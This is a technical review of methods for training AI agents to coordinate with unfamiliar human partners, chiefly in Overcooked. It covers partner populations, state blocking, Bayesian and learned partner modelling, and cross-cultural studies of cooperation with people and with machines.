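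The agent's internal state contains information about its partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from $z_t$ whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late checkpoint. The classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. The same approach did not work on the agent trained by self-play across kitchens, which had never played with weak partners. When the researchers applied this method to games with people, those classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked. The match was loose, and self-reported experience is only a rough guide to skill.

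The researchers also checked the agent's actions, because a classifier can find information that the agent never uses. In one position in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion and a pot further away contains two. The agent tends to use the nearest pot and leave a well-trained partner to fill it, but if the partner is poorly trained, it tends to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself. In all five kitchens, the agent's choices in the same state depended on the partner's level of training more than chance would explain.

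Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the internal state captures broad skill better than it captures a particular partner's intentions. Other methods try to identify the partner explicitly.

### When more variety does not help

The most varied set of partners does not always produce the best agent. Measured by $D$ across the five kitchens, a method called CoMeDi had the most varied partners (0.429), but its agents did worse in the human test than those from Cross-Environment Co-Play. The partners in Cross-Environment Co-Play scored 0.299, slightly less than those of Fictitious Co-Play (0.309) and the entropy bonus (0.336). This comparison does not isolate the effect of partner variety, because Cross-Environment Co-Play also adds varied kitchens and the prediction task. But Yu and colleagues found the same within a single method. When they kept every biased partner instead of filtering out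 near-duplicates, the set grew from 36 to 54 and the agent got worse in two of three kitchens.

Partners can differ in ways that don't change how the agent should respond. If a hundred partners take different routes to the same end of a table, they all call for the same response, and one partner who uses the other end adds more than ninety-nine of them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced CoMeDi, gives the example of two Overcooked conventions that differ only in how the cooks walk around and so remain compatible. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) found such superficial differences in a task where players have to meet at one of several rewarding places. A better set included partners heading for each place. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) aims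 for the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to any possible partner. On this view, designers should judge a population by how many different responses it requires from the agent.

CoMeDi trains partners to score well with themselves and badly with one another. A partner can lower its score with others by recognising a stranger and sabotaging the game, so CoMeDi includes a safeguard against this. *PopGen* (2026) warns that an agent trained with incoherent partners may learn to compensate for their behaviour in ways that are useless or harmful with realistic partners. Its experiments filled eight places with varying numbers of distinct partners. Going from three distinct partners to four raised performance by 34%, and the four seemed to represent most aspects of Overcooked.

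### The agent that ignores its partner

Even a well-chosen set of partners can produce an agent that treats everyone alike. Suppose there are two joint plans, each worth 10 points with a different half of the partners and nothing with the rest, and a safe plan worth 6 with everyone. Over ten rounds with the same partner, an agent could try one joint plan, switch to the other if it fails, and average 9.5 points per round. But early in training, the agent has not yet learned to choose a plan based on earlier rounds. Guessing between the joint plans earns it an average of 5 points per round and the safe plan earns 6, so training favours the safe plan. Because that plan works equally well with everyone, the agent cannot tell from the results which kind of partner it has.

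In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) make this objection to population training, warning that the best response may become a robust but static generalist. Their alternative rewards partners for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. It then rewards the agent for moving play towards the patterns of the highest-scoring teams. They tested it with 30 people, ten of whom each played with an agent, while the other twenty played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. Their agent significantly outperformed both the entropy-bonus agent and GAMMA in two of six combinations of kitchen and team size. With so few teams, the test could have missed smaller differences in the other four.

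The choice of partners can also affect whether the agent learns to ignore them. If every partner in the example accepts either joint plan, the agent can pick one and earn 10 points every time without looking at its partner. But that agent would average only 5 with people who each insist on one plan. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that a good training population must be specialised as well as diverse. A population is diverse if its games vary overall, and specialised if each partner's own games vary little. Two partners who choose ends of the table at random are as diverse as two with opposite habits, but only the pair with habits is specialised.

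Charakorn and colleagues found that training partners to score badly with one another produced diverse specialists, but the partners were overfitted to their own teammates, which made them less useful for training. The safeguard used in CoMeDi reduced the overfitting but could make partners less specialised, so Charakorn and colleagues developed further training that aims to preserve specialisation. *ConventionPlay* (2026) instead gives partners hidden limits on which conventions they can follow, so the agent has to explore what each partner can do.

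### Blocking states

State-Blocked Coordination, which *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* introduced in May 2026, makes specialists by declaring part of the game off limits. A partner loses points for entering a blocked state:

$$\tilde R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}) = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}) - \alpha\, \mathbb{1}\big[s_{t+1} \in \tilde{\mathcal{S}}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ contains both players' actions and $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ is the set of blocked states. In practice, the penalty grows smoothly as play approaches a blocked state. If the blocked state lies on the shortest route to the pot, the partner learns to go round the other way. It plays worse than an unrestricted cook but still makes soup competently, unlike a half-trained checkpoint.

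The method trains a single partner policy instead of a separate population. This policy takes the blocked states as an input, so changing them produces a different partner. The agent trains at the same time, playing half the time with this policy and half with copies of itself. It receives the ordinary reward and is not told which states are blocked.

Blocking an essential state, such as the one in which a cook picks up a dish, would produce partners who cannot do the job. The method therefore estimates how much value $\Delta V$ the team loses when a state is blocked, and chooses states to block with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V}$. As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the choice shifts from uniform to favouring states with a small $\Delta V$. At $\beta = 1$, a state with $\Delta V = 5$ is about 90 times less likely to be blocked than one with $\Delta V = 0.5$.

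*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses cross-play within each method to compare the main sources of variety. The last column covers a task in which four agents must reach four different destinations.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination | Four destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 | 77 |
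| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 | 236 |
| Entropy bonus | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 | 128 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 | 146 |
| Self-play in varied kitchens | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 | not tested |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 | 957 |

Four agents can divide four destinations among themselves in 24 ways, and the older methods rarely prepared an agent for a division other than its own. State blocking scored nearly as high with other partners as it did in self-play, where it scored 982. Its designers tuned its settings for each environment and ran the rival methods from their official code, which may account for some of its lead. Fictitious Co-Play, the simplest population method, also did better than the entropy bonus and GAMMA in every column.

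In further experiments in Counter Circuit, more varied partners did not always improve results. Choosing blocked states uniformly, which gives the widest range of partners, lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 119. Blocking at most one state at a time worked best in Counter Circuit and in most other kitchens, and increasing the penalty eventually hurt performance. When the agent trained only with blocked partners, the score was only 69, so it also needed practice with a fully capable partner.

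The 40 people who played with the agents did best with the state-blocking agent in all five kitchens. They also collided with it least per delivery and rated their coordination with it as the most fluent. No experiment has yet compared the state-blocking agent with Cross-Environment Co-Play.

### Why artificial variety can miss people

The population objective prepares an agent only for the kinds of partner in the training population, and it weights each kind by how common it is there. Suppose 95% of the training partners make onion soup and 5% make tomato soup. A policy that scores 100 with onion cooks and 0 with tomato cooks averages 95, so it beats one that scores 90 with both. If the people the agent later works with are evenly split, the first policy averages 50 and the second still averages 90. Sampling difficult partners more often during training would help here, but it cannot help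 with kinds of partner missing from the population.

Designers cannot tell from a set of partners alone what it lacks. Liang and colleagues compared artificial and human games by their codes $z$ and found that the artificial populations left parts of the human range uncovered. Adding partners at random fills such gaps slowly. Ten independent yes-or-no habits give 1,024 combinations, and Strouse and colleagues expected that complex games might need an unrealistically large population. An agent can manage with fewer partners if many combinations call for the same response, but designers need some evidence about people to find out which habits matter to them.

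The human tests consistently show that training with a varied set of partners works better than plain self-play, but they do not show which source of variety is best. Each new method did best in the test that its own designers ran, and the ranking of older methods varies between tests. GAMMA did better than the entropy bonus in Liang and colleagues' test. In Sheng and Paleja's test, which used a kitchen where making soup takes a long chain of steps, people averaged 174 with GAMMA and 217 with the entropy-bonus agent. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one game, which *OvercookedV2* (2025) considers inadequate for comparing methods of zero-shot coordination.

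Frozen partners also differ from people in that they never adapt to the agent, and they act at every timestep without a human reaction delay. Adding more frozen partners does not remove these differences.

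## Inferring a partner's skill and habits during play

A best response to a population earns the highest average reward across it, but can be far from the best response to any one partner. To do better, an agent has to infer its partner's type during play and adapt to it. Zhu and colleagues' filter for forgetful people estimated a single number, the rate of forgetting. The same reasoning works for any partner type whose behaviour the agent can predict.

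### Bayes' rule over partner types

Suppose the designers can list the possible types and know each type's policy $\pi_\theta$ and how common it is, $p(\theta)$. After the partner has taken actions $b_1, \dots, b_t$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_t$, the agent's belief in type $\theta$ is

$$p(\theta \mid b_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi_\theta(b_k \mid s_k)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi_{\theta'}(b_k \mid s_k)} .$$

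A type gains weight when the partner's actions are more likely under it than under the other types. The denominator makes the beliefs add up to 1.

Take a kitchen with a shortcut that experts use 90% of the time and novices 40%. The agent starts with equal belief in each. After three shortcuts in a row, its belief that the partner is an expert is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^3}{0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.4^3} = \frac{0.3645}{0.3965} \approx 92\% .$$

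The agent's belief that its partner is an expert was 69% after the first shortcut and 84% after the second. If the partner then takes the long route, which experts do 10% of the time and novices 60%, the belief falls to 65%. A novice is six times as likely as an expert to take the long route once, while an expert is only about five times as likely as a novice to take two shortcuts.

The belief is useful only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose leaving all the deliveries to the partner earns 10 points a round with an expert and nothing with a novice, while sharing them earns 7 with either. The agent should leave the deliveries to the partner once it puts the probability that the partner is an expert above 70%. It therefore shares them until the partner takes the second shortcut, then hands them over, and goes back to sharing after the partner takes the long way round.

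An agent with a correct belief about its partner may still act wrongly. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents in Overcooked that keep following an old plan after the partner has moved on to a different job. Its agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the partner's current job. Because it doesn't know how the partner carries out each job, it assumes the partner would do it the same way the agent would. When the partner's recent actions are too unlikely under the current best guess, the agent replans. Simpler triggers could earn similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game, roughly a hundred times as often as this agent. All the partners were artificial.

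### A vector instead of a list

A few habits can combine into a great many types, and the designers would need a policy for each. Most recent methods therefore let a neural network decide what to remember. A recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at every timestep, compresses the history into a vector $z_t$, and the agent's policy depends on that vector:

$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t),$$

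where $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $a_{t-1}$ is its own last action. The vector does the job of the belief, but it need not contain probabilities or correspond to types that a designer would recognise.

Such a network can learn about partners from the score alone. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Overcooked with partners whose speeds at preparing ingredients and serving soup varied. The agents could tell their partners which job to do. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to predict the partners' speeds from the agents' memory, much as Zhang and colleagues later did for skill in Cross-Environment Co-Play. The classifiers' accuracy at predicting speed started at chance and rose during the game.

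When the agent could not assign jobs, its memory held much less information about the partner, even less than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. This may help explain why memory made so little difference in Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments, since an agent gains nothing by remembering something about its partner that would not change what it does.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compresses recorded games between artificial partners into vectors, as GAMMA does, and then groups the vectors into a list of clusters. The agent trains with partners from each cluster and receives the partner's cluster as an input. During play, it predicts the partner's next action under each cluster and shifts its belief towards the clusters whose predictions are most accurate, while allowing for the partner to change strategy. The paper reports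 better results than existing methods, both with artificial partners and in an online study with people.

### Predicting the partner's actions

The score is a slow teacher, because the reward for a soup arrives long after the partner revealed the habit that mattered. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a second training signal. Their method, LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling), trains the vector to predict what the partner is seeing and doing:

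$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big\|g_o(z_t) - o^{p}_t\big\|^2 - \log g_b(b_t \mid z_t)\Big].$$

Here $o^p_t$ is the partner's observation, and $g_o$ and $g_b$ are the parts of the network that make the two predictions. The second term is the behaviour-cloning loss with $z_t$ in place of the full history. The method needs the partner's observations only in training, when the partner is a program. During play, the agent computes $z_t$ from its own observations and actions.

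In one of the three test games, two players must each reach the landmark of their own colour but can see only the other's colour, so they have to exchange messages. After 10 timesteps, both the partner's action and the agent's own colour could be decoded from the vector with more than 90% accuracy. In all three games, LIAM's scores were closer to those of an agent that could see everything the partner saw and did than to those of a recurrent agent without the prediction task.

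Papoudakis and colleagues also trained a version only to identify which of ten partners it was playing with. In two of the games it could not distinguish them reliably, and it scored lower than LIAM. All the partners were artificial, and the same ten policies were used for training and testing, so the results don't show how LIAM performs with unfamiliar partners.

### A reward for identifying the partner

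Prediction helps an agent interpret what it sees, but does not teach it to seek out more information. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, built a version of Overcooked in which the agent must go and observe its partner. The agent prepares dishes in one room and passes them over a counter to a partner who delivers them. There are nine recipes, and each partner handles only the ingredients and dishes of one preferred recipe. A wall blocks the agent's view of the lower half of the kitchen, so it has to walk there to see what the partner is doing, and the walk earns no points.

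Their method, PACE, pays the agent for finding out. A network estimates from everything the agent has seen which training partner it has, and the agent's reward becomes

$$r_t + c\,\hat{p}(\text{true partner} \mid \text{history}),$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward and $c$ falls to zero during training. The extra reward is possible because the training program knows which partner it chose. During real play the agent receives no such reward, but by then it has learned to look.

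Over five games with each new partner, PACE completed the right dish 55% of the time, while five other methods, including LIAM, did so about 10% of the time or less. Without the extra reward, PACE's success rate was 17%. The agent trained this way still learned to identify partners from what it saw, but it had settled early in training on never visiting the lower room. Even with the reward, PACE is far from ideal play, since best responses designed separately for each partner succeeded every time.

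Ma and colleagues also ran a small test with ten people, who played 54 five-game sessions. The success rate was 50% with PACE and 7% with a version of LIAM with memory of earlier games.

### Estimating what a partner can do

A vector that an agent learns in one kitchen is usually of no use in another task. A fact such as "this person cannot lift heavy objects" applies everywhere. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, published in July, therefore describe a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as being able to chop vegetables or pick things up in the bedroom. Their agent updates the list after each task:

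1. It draws 500 possible lists at random.
2. For each list, it plans how the pair would do the task if the partner had exactly those abilities.
3. It keeps the lists whose plans come close to what actually happened.
4. It credits the partner with an ability if more than half of the kept lists include it.

An agent can infer a partner's skill and habits with an approximate form of Bayes' rule when the probability of the partner's behaviour is too hard to calculate. This method requires no training population, and the agent can use the result to plan a different task with the same partner.

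After five tasks, the estimates were almost perfect in a simulated household, but about a fifth of the estimated abilities were still wrong in Overcooked. The agent gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but for two of three kinds of partner it did not get better at matching the partner's choices. Several plans work equally well in Overcooked, so knowing what partners can do does not show which plan they will pick.

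Tisnikar and colleagues also tested the method on people, but only using recordings of their play. Fifteen people each played 15 games with a fixed assistant while the software restricted some of their actions, so the researchers knew which abilities each player had. The basic method got 49%, 75% and 46% of the abilities wrong for the three sets of restrictions. It compares each game with the single plan its planner produces, which people rarely followed. A second version compares each game with up to 50 different plans, and got 29%, 39% and 27% wrong.

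That is a clear improvement, but the estimates are still poor. The first and third sets each removed three of the ten abilities, so assuming that everyone had all ten would have been wrong 30% of the time. No one has yet tested whether the estimates help an agent during live play with people.

### Routines for different partners

Another approach gives the agent several ways of playing and lets it switch between them. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses a "skill", a routine that lasts for several timesteps, and a low-level policy chooses the individual moves. If both levels learn only from the score, the skills often collapse into a single way of playing. Two papers from May 2026 add rewards to prevent this.

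The method of Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, rewards a routine $z$ for differing from the agent's average behaviour in the same state:

$$r_{\text{extra}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{low}}(\cdot \mid s, z)\,\|\,\bar\pi_{\text{low}}(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\bar\pi_{\text{low}}$ averages over the routines the agent might have chosen. If the agent chooses equally between one routine that always goes clockwise and another that always goes anticlockwise, each earns 0.69. Two identical routines earn nothing. The formula does not mention the partner, so the high-level policy has to learn from the score which routine suits whom.

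In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the same three researchers change the extra reward to take the partner into account. They compare stretches of play from games with different partners. The reward is high when stretches under the same routine resemble one another and differ from stretches under other routines. This should discourage routines that differ only in details unrelated to the partner.

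Both methods did better than Fictitious Co-Play and HiPT, an earlier hierarchical method, when paired with unfamiliar artificial partners and with a human proxy. In Cramped Room, the two new methods scored 149 and 150 with the proxy, compared with 119 for Fictitious Co-Play and 93 for HiPT.

Both papers also report tests with people, 24 in the first and 19 in the second. Each person played with the new agent and with HiPT, and people scored higher with the new agent in all five kitchens. But the two papers report the same average scores, to the nearest point, for both agents in every kitchen, although their methods and numbers of participants differ. Both texts also report gains of 22% to 47%, while the scores in their tables imply gains of about 30% to 75%. The two studies should not count as independent evidence until someone explains why their results match.

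### Too little time to learn

An agent with a new partner has to act before it knows much. In one of Papoudakis and colleagues' games, the agent wrongly concluded by timestep 7 that its colour was blue and headed for the blue landmark. It corrected itself a few timesteps later, after seeing how the partner reacted to more of its messages.

The agent needs longer to identify a partner's type when the types behave more alike. If experts took the shortcut 60% of the time and novices 50%, the agent would need to see 14 shortcuts in a row, rather than three, to be 92% sure its partner was an expert, and many short tasks would end before then.

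### The cost of testing a partner

An agent can learn a partner's type faster by taking an action just to see how the partner responds. In the shortcut example, it could leave all the deliveries to an unknown partner for one round and see whether any arrive. That earns 5 points on average instead of 7, so the agent loses 2 points by testing. Once it knows the type, it can earn 10 with an expert and 7 with a novice, or 8.5 on average, which is 1.5 more per round than before. The test is therefore worthwhile only if at least two more rounds remain.

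Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off in Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. Players see the opponent's card only if neither folds. In the first 10 of 100 hands with a new opponent, the PACE agent played more aggressively to see more cards. It gave up some early winnings, but over all 100 hands it averaged 0.047 chips per hand, compared with 0.027 for the best rival method.

The right amount of testing depended on how many hands the agent would play. An agent trained for 20-hand meetings did best over the first 20 hands. Over 150 hands it averaged 0.046, while an agent trained for 150-hand meetings averaged 0.053.

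These calculations count only points. A person may also get annoyed if the agent tests them by leaving them all the deliveries, and training on the score alone gives the agent no incentive to avoid this.

### Unable or unwilling

Suppose a partner never takes a shortcut. They may not know about it, or they may know about it and prefer the other route. If both types of partner would have behaved identically in every situation so far, Bayes' rule has multiplied their weights by the same numbers, so the agent's relative belief in them has not changed. Armstrong and Mindermann described a broader version of this problem for goals and biases.

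When an agent makes plans, it matters whether a partner is unable to do a task or prefers not to. Tisnikar and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves a household robot to carry a bulky object. If the person cannot lift it, any plan that needs them to lift it will fail. If they would just rather not, they could still help when the robot is busy elsewhere.

To distinguish a partner's abilities from their preferences, the agent needs a situation in which the two lead to different behaviour, such as one where the preferred route is blocked. Waiting for such a situation takes time, and creating one is another test with drawbacks. Tisnikar and colleagues estimate abilities but not preferences, and they suggest modelling both together in future work.

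### A partner outside every known type

Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with one another. Suppose an expert stands still on 1% of turns and a novice on 2%, and the partner stands still for five turns in a row. The agent's belief that the partner is a novice rises from 50% to 97%, although a novice would stand still for all five turns only about three times in a billion. The partner may instead be struggling with the controls or waiting for the agent to move.

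Learned vectors have a similar weakness. Ma and colleagues trained PACE with 18 partners each time but varied how many of the nine recipes the partners wanted. The success rate with new partners, who could want any of the nine, was 19% after training on two recipes, 39% after four, 49% after six and 55% after all nine.

A cautious agent can check whether its best guess explains the partner's behaviour at all. Goel and colleagues use such a check to trigger replanning, measuring how likely the latest actions were under the agent's belief before it is updated. If every new best guess soon fails the check, the partner probably matches none of the listed types. The threshold has to allow for the number of actions, since a long sequence has a low probability even under the right type.

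The designers can also add a type for "none of these", which chooses among the six actions at random. If the agent initially gives this type a probability of 1%, seeing the partner stand still for five turns raises it to more than 99%. The agent can then switch to a plan that requires little from the partner, such as sharing the deliveries for 7 points.

Ma and colleagues compared their method with GSCU, which in poker can fall back on the policy with the best worst-case result when it is unsure of its opponent. That policy's guarantee does not hold in games with a shared reward, where playing cautiously can also stop the agent from learning. In the kitchen with nine recipes, GSCU's cautious policy rarely made the dish the partner wanted. The partner stood still most of the time, so the agent learned almost nothing about the partner's preferences. An agent in that position would do better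 to keep trying different dishes, as long as making a wrong one does little harm.

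## Differences between cultures

An agent that learns from people in one country may later work with people in another. The new partners may follow different conventions, so two people who both want to coordinate may still fail. They may be more or less willing to make a sacrifice for a stranger. They may also treat a machine differently from a person. A designer who confuses these differences will change the wrong part of the partner model $\pi_\theta$.

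### Conventions

A driver going from France to Britain has to switch sides of the road, but needn't become more or less cooperative. *ConventionPlay* uses the side of the road and language as examples of conventions, and allows for policies that can follow several conventions, depending on the partner. Someone who speaks English and French can work with speakers of either language if they can tell which one the other person speaks.

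For conventions such as which side of the road to drive on, knowing the country is nearly enough to predict what people will do. If 999 drivers in 1,000 keep left, an agent gains very little by studying each driver before choosing a side. The relevant country is the one people are driving in rather than the one they come from, since a French driver in Britain also keeps left.

Most conventions in games are less uniform, and there is little evidence on how they vary by country. *Collectivism-individualism* tested people in games where players had to match each other's choices without communicating. Players from a more collectivist background coordinated better, but the paper notes that the particular games may explain part of this. Groups other than nations can also have their own conventions, such as the Hanabi players who share a website and follow the H-group system.

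### Willingness to cooperate with strangers

*Homo cooperans* (*Science*, 2026), the largest study of cooperation, reports an experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries. Each person was paired with a stranger from their own country and chose between \$100 and \$70, or the local equivalent. If both took the \$70, the researchers would donate \$400 to fight global warming. A random draw decided which choices led to real payments. About two-thirds of participants cooperated by taking the \$70.

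Cooperation rates vary widely between countries. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier working paper on the same game, analysed the choices of 50,339 people. Cooperation ranged from 28% in Egypt to 91–92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. The chance that two random strangers from the same country both cooperate therefore ranges from 8% to 84%. Rates differed significantly in 63% of country pairs, and their spread was four times what chance would produce.

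Spadaro and colleagues (2022), by contrast, synthesised 1,506 earlier studies and found little variation in cooperation across 70 societies, as Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) note in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. Andre and colleagues found no correlation between the country estimates in that synthesis and their own.

Andre and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain why their results disagree with the synthesis. Their study put the same choice to representative samples in each country. The synthesis combined experiments that differed in group size, payment, communication and punishment, and corrected for those differences statistically. Errors in the corrections can hide real differences between countries. Also, 85% of the studies in the synthesis used unrepresentative student samples, and 80% took place in Western countries. Students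 may resemble one another more than whole populations do, but this cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the correlation with the synthesis was still zero when Andre and colleagues restricted their own data to educated people under 35.

The *Science* experiment has its own weakness, because the reward for cooperating was a climate donation. Someone who would gladly help a stranger might still take the \$100 if they cared little about global warming or doubted that anyone would make the donation. Some evidence suggests that the game measures more than attitudes to climate donations. Countries with higher cooperation rates also have more blood donors, and they tend to cooperate more in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, an online study that used a game with cash rewards. But the second link is weak, as cooperation rates in one experiment account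 for only about 9% of the variance in the other. A country's rate in one game is therefore a poor predictor of its rate in another.

Circumstances can also matter more than nationality. In *Cooperation, decision time, and culture*, 1,462 people, mostly American or Indian, repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a shared pot. In the first round, most American players cooperated and most Indian players did not. After their neighbours in the game failed to cooperate, large majorities of both groups also chose not to.

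The most relevant evidence for a household robot may come from everyday life. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* analysed video of people at home and in villages as they passed a knife, took a pot off the fire or switched on a light for someone. These small favours among family and friends varied less between cultures than behaviour with high stakes or anonymous partners. The tasks in Overcooked are more like these favours than like giving up \$30 for a climate charity, though the players are usually strangers.

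People's decisions also depend on what they expect others to do. According to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026), people expected 47% of others to cooperate, but 69% did, and people underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries. The link between expecting cooperation and cooperating was strong in Finland but much weaker in Egypt. A model in which people cooperate when they expect others to may therefore need to vary both the starting level and the strength of this link by country.

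### How people treat machines

Karpus and colleagues tested whether people cooperate as readily with a machine as with a person. They recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people in the United States whom they had studied earlier. Each participant played one game, once, with either another person or an AI agent.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can cooperate, which gives each player 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The human players earned real money for their points. The AI agent cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

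The percentages who cooperated were as follows:

| Game and role | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI | US, with a person | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust, second player | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

The second player's choice in the Trust game is the clearest test, because this player already knows the first player has cooperated. Americans were less than half as likely to return an AI agent's trust as a person's. In Japan the drop was much smaller and not statistically significant. Most people in both countries expected the AI to cooperate in this game, so low expectations of the machine can't explain the difference.

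People who had exploited a cooperative partner then rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Those who had exploited an AI agent averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5, while Japanese participants reported about as much guilt towards a machine as towards a person. Guilt might therefore explain the difference in behaviour, but participants gave the ratings after making their choices, and Karpus and colleagues present the link only as a correlation.

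The study's abstract describes the exploitation of machines as absent in Japan, but the data do not establish this. Across the two games combined, 61% of the relevant Japanese players cooperated with AI and 69% with people. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

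Karpus and colleagues recruited the two samples separately through online labour markets, so the results could also differ between countries because of who signs up for such work or when each study ran. The samples had largely similar demographics, and the Trust game result held after adjusting for age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory. But the researchers use "culture" to mean country of residence, and acknowledge that language or economic circumstances could explain the difference.

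An earlier paper, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2019), found no difference between Japan and the United States. In its experiment, 945 people in the two countries played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a computer script that they believed was either a person or a machine. This partner had a face typical of one of the two countries. When the face was typical of the other country, people cooperated in 41% of rounds with supposed humans and 34% with supposed machines. When it was typical of their own, they treated the two alike. The partner's expressions mattered more. People cooperated about 45% of the time when it looked pleased after mutual cooperation and sorry after exploiting them, and 29% when its expressions suggested the opposite attitude. A face, or 20 rounds of experience, may remove the difference between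 countries that Karpus and colleagues found in a single game with a faceless agent.

There is some reason to doubt the popular explanation for that contrast, which is that Japanese people see machines as more like humans. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot and rate how humanlike it was. Ratings were high in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but lower in Japan, where they were closer to those in the United States, Germany and South Korea. In a second experiment with 2,400 people, making the chatbot more humanlike did not raise trust everywhere.

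### Why records of human pairs can mislead

Behaviour cloning usually uses data from games between people. If people treat machines differently, a clone trained on this data predicts how someone would treat another person rather than the agent.

The Trust game shows how many points an agent can lose by relying on records of people playing each other. An agent that plays first can take 30 points, or trust the other player and earn 70 if they cooperate, so trusting is better on average only when the chance of cooperation is above 43%. In records of Americans playing each other, the cooperation rate is 75%, which would give the agent an expected 52.5 points. But only 34% of Americans cooperated with an AI agent, so an agent that trusts them earns 23.8 points on average, less than the 30 it could have taken. For Japanese players, the rate is 66% in the records and 56% with an AI agent, so the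 records overestimate cooperation but trusting is still the right choice.

In Overcooked nobody can gain at the agent's expense, so this error should not arise. It could arise in traffic, where a driver may push in front of a self-driving car that is sure to give way. Designers of such agents need records of people interacting with machines in each place where the agents will work.

### Learning a group's values from its play

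If groups behave differently, an agent might learn what each group values by watching its members. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of Overcooked in which the two cooks have separate scores. The left cook is close to the onions, while the right cook has a long walk to reach them. The left cook can save the other the trip by placing an onion on a "bridge" between the two kitchens, but then has less time to make soup.

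Of the 300 people in the United States who played, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played three one-minute rounds with a program they thought was another person. In the first round, they had the easy side, and the program called for help whenever it passed the bridge carrying nothing. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21).

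The players then changed sides for a round, and the program shared onions with a random half of them. When the players returned to the easy side, those who had received help shared significantly more than before, while the others did not. The difference between the ethnic groups was significant only in the first round.

The researchers used the first round for inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain people's behaviour. From the recordings they cut out 2,958 short stretches, each beginning when a player picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. They described each moment by 18 numbers, such as the cook's position relative to the stove and whether the other cook was holding an onion. The learning then went as follows:

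1. A small neural network turns the 18 numbers into a reward. At first its output is arbitrary.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise that reward.
3. The program counts how often this policy visits each state.
4. It compares the counts with the human ones. Where people went more often than the policy, it raises the reward, and where they went less often, it lowers it.
5. It repeats the process from step 2 until the policy's play resembles the human play.

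In symbols, the correction to the reward $r$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r} = \mu_D - \mathbb{E}[\mu_\pi],$$

where $\mu_D$ is how often people visit each state and $\mathbb{E}[\mu_\pi]$ is how often the current policy is expected to. Across all participants, 16% of the stretches ended at the bridge. If a policy trained to match them took only 5% of its onions there, the next correction would make the bridge more rewarding.

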